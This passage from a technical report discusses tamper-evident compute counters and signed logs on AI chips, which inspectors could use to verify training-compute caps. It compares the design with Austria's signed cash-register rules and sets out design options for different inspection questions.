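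*CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to the three comparisons, in a storage system for confidential virtual machines, which are rented virtual computers that the cloud company can't look into. Each log entry contains its own counter value and the previous entry's, and a keyed hash ties both values to the entry's content. When a program opens the log, the system checks that every entry contains its predecessor's value and compares the first and last values with those in the log's index.

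These virtual machines have no permanent counter, so the system gets one from a trusted service elsewhere. It still wrote large files at about 99% of the disk's full speed and read them at 81% to 99%. These speeds suggest that the cryptography needn't be the bottleneck, though they don't apply directly to a stream of 200-byte records.

The counters in all these systems number messages or changes to stored data, and none measures computation. The systems also assume that nobody breaks into the trusted hardware. Giantsidi and colleagues trust the card's manufacturer and physical package, and Sommer and colleagues exclude physical attacks. These systems therefore show that the records fit together logically, but they provide little evidence that the 52 protected bytes would survive a determined attack by an operator who could have the AI chip in its own building for years.

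### Slow counters and batches

Permanent counters are slow to update. According to Sommer and colleagues, the counters in SGX, an older Intel system of protected program areas, take 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wear out within days. At that speed, a device could update such a counter 4 to 17 times a second.

The counter can easily keep up with one update a minute, but its memory may wear out. Five years of updates at that rate would total 2.6 million, as many as the SGX counter could make in two to eight days of continuous use. For a chip that logged 10,000 kernel launches a second, the counter's speed would be a more immediate problem, because each update would have to cover between 600 and 2,500 launches.

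The usual solution is batching, in which one slow update secures many records. If the chip logs one record a minute and copies its counter and chain head to permanent memory every hour, each batch has 60 records, and a power failure can disconnect up to 60 records from the chain.

Sommer and colleagues let users choose between two kinds of batching. In blocking mode, the system accepts no more changes until it has secured the current batch, so a crash can undo at most one batch. In non-blocking mode, it keeps accepting changes while it secures the batch, so a crash can undo up to two.

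Blocking mode is the better choice for an AI chip that uses hourly batches. In non-blocking mode, the chip would have to round its counter up by two hours of work at peak speed after each failure. If it restarted every day for 90 days, it could overcount by 6.5 × 10^20 operations, or 21% of its real total, compared with 10% in blocking mode. Blocking mode would stop the chip for at most a quarter of a second every hour, or 0.007% of its time, even with a counter as slow as those in SGX.

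An operator could deliberately cut the power to remove an hour of records from a bound log's chain, but this is a poor way to hide work because the inspector will ask the operator to explain more work than the chip performed. At 40% of peak speed, the chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, but the restart record adds up to 3.6 × 10^18 to the unexplained total.

### Getting every certificate from the operator

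Baker and colleagues consider the same problem for chips that issue a signed certificate about each job. The certificate could attest to data that the inspector later uses to check which models, data and code the job involved. An operator with something to hide would withhold some of the certificates. Baker and colleagues list several ways to prevent this, which an agreement could combine.

| Method | How the inspector notices a missing certificate | Main weakness |
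|---|---|---|
| Stored count | The chip reports 20 certificates and the operator supplies 19 | The count doesn't show how much work the missing one covers |
| Stored certificates | The chip supplies its own copy | The chip needs much more protected storage |
| Continuously powered memory | The chip supplies its own copy, unless it lost power | A power cut erases the copies |
| Compute accounting | The certificates explain less work than the chips did | The inspector needs a trustworthy total |
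| Offline licensing | The chip limits its own functions until it gets a receipt | A lost message can stop an honest operator's chips |

The stored count has to include certificates the chip is still preparing. If it covered only finished ones, an operator could hide a three-month training run by never letting its job end. A fuse-based counter could hold the count.

Continuously powered memory avoids the slow writes to permanent memory, but the inspector has to know that nobody turned the chip off. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to prove this. The chip could record the time since it started, or the inspector could send it an encrypted password at startup and ask for it back later, since a chip that had lost power would no longer have it. Either check would reveal a power cut, but the inspector couldn't recover the lost certificates. Continuously powered memory therefore suits short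 periods between inspections better than a whole quarter.

In compute accounting, each certificate records how much computation a job took, for instance in chip-hours. Baker and colleagues assume that the inspector can verify the total separately, perhaps because the operator claims that all its chips ran almost without a break. An operator who instead claims that the chips were idle for a third of the quarter can leave out a third of the chip-hours, and the certificates will still add up to the claimed total. A cumulative counter would expose this, because its total would include the omitted work. Baker and colleagues also mention that an operator could run the chips faster than their rated speed and do more work in the same number of hours. Counting operations instead of time solves this problem, because the count rises faster when the chips do.

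Offline licensing makes the operator deliver certificates while the work is still running. Each chip periodically sends its certificates to the inspector and loses some of its functions if it gets no receipt. An operator who withheld a certificate would have to finish the hidden work before the chip lost those functions.

A bound log combines a stored count with compute accounting. The record number shows how many records are missing, and the counter shows how much work they covered. If the inspector also requires a signed reading before issuing the next licence, every chip has to report regularly to keep working. At the example site, with licences of 10^20 operations, each chip would provide a reading at least once every 10^20 operations. If the operator couldn't hold a second licence in reserve, the site could perform at most 10^24 operations between readings.

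### Austrian cash registers

Shops in Austria already have to keep a record that combines a running total with linked entries. A shop can evade tax by deleting cash sales from its records, much as an AI operator could delete records of training. According to the Austrian finance ministry's guide *Cash Register and Receipt Issuing Obligation*, every receipt has needed an electronic signature since 1 April 2017.

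RetailForce's *Requirements for a cash register* lists the data that the signature covers, including the receipt number, the date and time, the amounts at each tax rate, the encrypted value of the turnover counter, and the signature value of the previous receipt. According to the software company fiskaltrust, the turnover counter is stored in the cash register and continuously adds up its cash transactions. Staff training entries must not change it.

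The ordinance behind these rules has a technical annex, and the text published by AW Verlag requires the exported log to guarantee that each receipt's signature links to the next receipt. An English translation of the ordinance from the Austrian Economic Chamber, WKO (2015), defines a monthly counter that stores the turnover total at the end of each month.

Suppose a bakery's turnover counter stands at €5,000 and the next three sales are for €12, €40 and €8. The receipts contain encrypted totals of €5,012, €5,052 and €5,060. If the baker deletes the second receipt, the chain is broken because the third still contains the second's signature value. An inspector who decrypts the totals also sees a rise of €48 between the two remaining receipts, although the later sale was for only €8. The inspector can work out that the missing sale was worth €40, but not what was sold.

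Every customer takes home a copy of the total, encrypted so that they can't see how much the shop earns. The signed receipts also make it risky for the shop to rewrite the log, because it can't change the copies that customers have kept. AI chips have no customers who keep receipts, so the inspector has to collect signed readings instead.

The rules also require checks at fixed times. Ordinance text quoted in a WKO brochure requires businesses to check the signature and the encrypted counter on a register's first receipt, directly after registering it. If either fails, they must treat the register as if its signature unit had broken down. At the end of each year, they must print, check and keep a receipt containing the counter's value. A specification for AI chips could likewise require a test reading when the operator installs a chip and another at the end of each reporting period.

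The Austrian system keeps the turnover counter in the cash register and the signing key in a separate signature unit. Someone who manipulated the register's software could send the unit a false total, and the unit would sign it. A sale that staff never enter doesn't appear anywhere. An AI chip should therefore keep its counter, hash chain and key inside the same protected area, with a protected connection to the meter.

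### Several counters instead of a log

Answering some questions requires more than one total but not a full log. A chip could keep a separate counter for each job and a main counter for all its work. The operator's software would tell the chip which job is running, and the chip would add every operation to both that job's counter and the main counter. The job counters must always add up to the main counter.

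At the example site, each chip would need five job counters, one for each of the four models and one for tests and experiments. Across the site, the job counters would have to add up to the 3.11 × 10^25 operations on the main counters. If the operator left out the counters for model D, the inspector would find 3.0 × 10^24 operations missing. With the main counter, each chip would hold six 12-byte values, which would take 72 bytes of protected state. The inspector would learn how big each job was but not when it ran.

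The operator must not be able to delete a job counter and start a new one under the same name. Levin and colleagues prevent this on their device with a master counter that numbers each new counter and never decreases. A replacement for counter 3 would therefore get a higher number. On an AI chip, the work of the deleted counter would also remain in the main total, so the inspector would notice that something was missing.

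The job names are still the operator's claims, and this design provides no one-minute records, kernel hashes or snapshots to check them against. Adding counters for data traffic would help a little. If a job that supposedly answered users' questions exchanged as much data per operation as a training run, the inspector would have reason to ask about it.

### Choosing a design

The main options, roughly in order of how much the inspector learns, are:

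1. Rare readings of one counter, such as at the start and end of each quarter.
2. Frequent readings of the same counter, such as once a day.
3. Several counters, with separate totals for jobs, number formats or data traffic.
4. A bound log that the operator keeps, with signed readings for the inspector and access to selected records.
5. A bound log that the operator hands over in full.

The order is approximate. For example, daily readings of a single counter reveal the site's schedule, which quarterly job counters hide. The fourth option can reveal less than either if the bound log holds commitments instead of plain numbers. But the list is a good place to start, because a designer should stop at the first option that is enough to answer the inspector's question.

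Whoever chooses the design should therefore first settle the question that the inspector needs to answer. "Is this site doing anything dangerous?" is too vague to answer from any record. An inspector could instead ask, "Did any model trained here use more than 10^25 operations?" This question contains a quantity and a limit, and it makes clear that the inspector has to separate one model's work from the rest.

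Next, the designer should calculate the most work the site could do. A site with only 128 of the example chips can't reach 10^25 operations in 90 days. A reliable list of the chips is therefore enough to show that a run confined to that site and those 90 days didn't cross that limit, and nobody needs to read a counter.

For larger sites, the time between signed readings depends on how much unrecorded work the inspector can tolerate after a failure:

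longest interval = tolerated operations / (number of chips × peak speed)

If the inspector accepts a tenth of the EU threshold, or 10^24 operations, the example site's chips have to report every 10^5 seconds (about 28 hours). At a site with 100,000 chips, the interval would be 2.8 hours. The same intervals apply to the bound log, since signed readings also protect it against rollback.

| Question | Least revealing option that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
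|---|---|---|
| Did the site stay below a cap on its total work? | Rare readings, or frequent ones if failures or resets are a concern | What the work was |
| Did a chip stay within its licence? | A meter that counts down, with a reading at each renewal | What the owner used the licence for |
| How large was one run? | Several counters if the inspector can trust the labels; otherwise a bound log | Work on the same model elsewhere |
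| What type of work did the chips do? | A bound log kept by the operator, with random checks | Jobs disguised as other jobs |
| What happened during an incident? | A bound log, opened in full for the chips and hours concerned | Anything that the chips didn't record |

A cap on the site's total is the easiest rule to check. Suppose the cap is 3.50 × 10^25 operations a quarter and the counters show 3.51 × 10^25. If up to 1.1 × 10^23 of that could come from rounding after restarts, the real total might be just below the cap, and the inspector can't prove a violation. Whoever writes the rule should specify in advance whether rounding counts for or against the operator; counting it against the operator gives them a reason to avoid restarts.

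A licence limits a chip's work in advance, so the regulator can enforce it without knowing the chip's history. The signed counter reading at renewal guards against hoarded licences. The allowance should cover every number format.

For the size of one run, the choice of design depends on how much the operator would gain by lying. A developer who reports to a regulator and risks a large fine for a false statement might be trustworthy enough for job counters. If a state is suspected of breaking a treaty, inspectors would need records they could test by redoing part of the work. In either case, the rule has to define how to treat repeated work.

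An inspector can't tell from the totals alone what type of work the chips did. A bound log ensures that the operator has accounted for every operation, and random checks test whether the log entries are true. The specification should therefore cover the evidence needed for those checks, such as checkpoints and lists of kernels, and how long the operator must keep it.

An incident usually concerns a short period. Suppose somebody ran a stolen model at the example site between 14:00 and 16:00 on day 35. The site's chips wrote 1.2 million records in those two hours, less than 0.1% of the quarter's log. The operator could open just those records, and the counter values would show that no work from that period was missing. The records wouldn't contain the users' questions or the model's answers, so investigators would need to get those from the operator's other files.

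Handing over the whole log makes sense if the inspector and the operator have no secrets from each other, as when a company audits its own data centre. It might also be a reasonable penalty for an operator who has already withheld records. Routinely requiring it between competitors or rival states would reveal far more than is necessary to answer any of the five questions.

Chip designers have a simpler choice than rule writers. A bound log needs only 40 more bytes of protected state than a single 12-byte counter, and a chip that supports one can also provide quarterly totals while the operator keeps the records closed. A chip with only a counter can't reconstruct a log when the rules change, and Ansari estimates that replacing enough of these chips with new ones would take about four years. It would be sensible to build chips that can keep the bound log and let each agreement specify how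 much of it the inspector may see.
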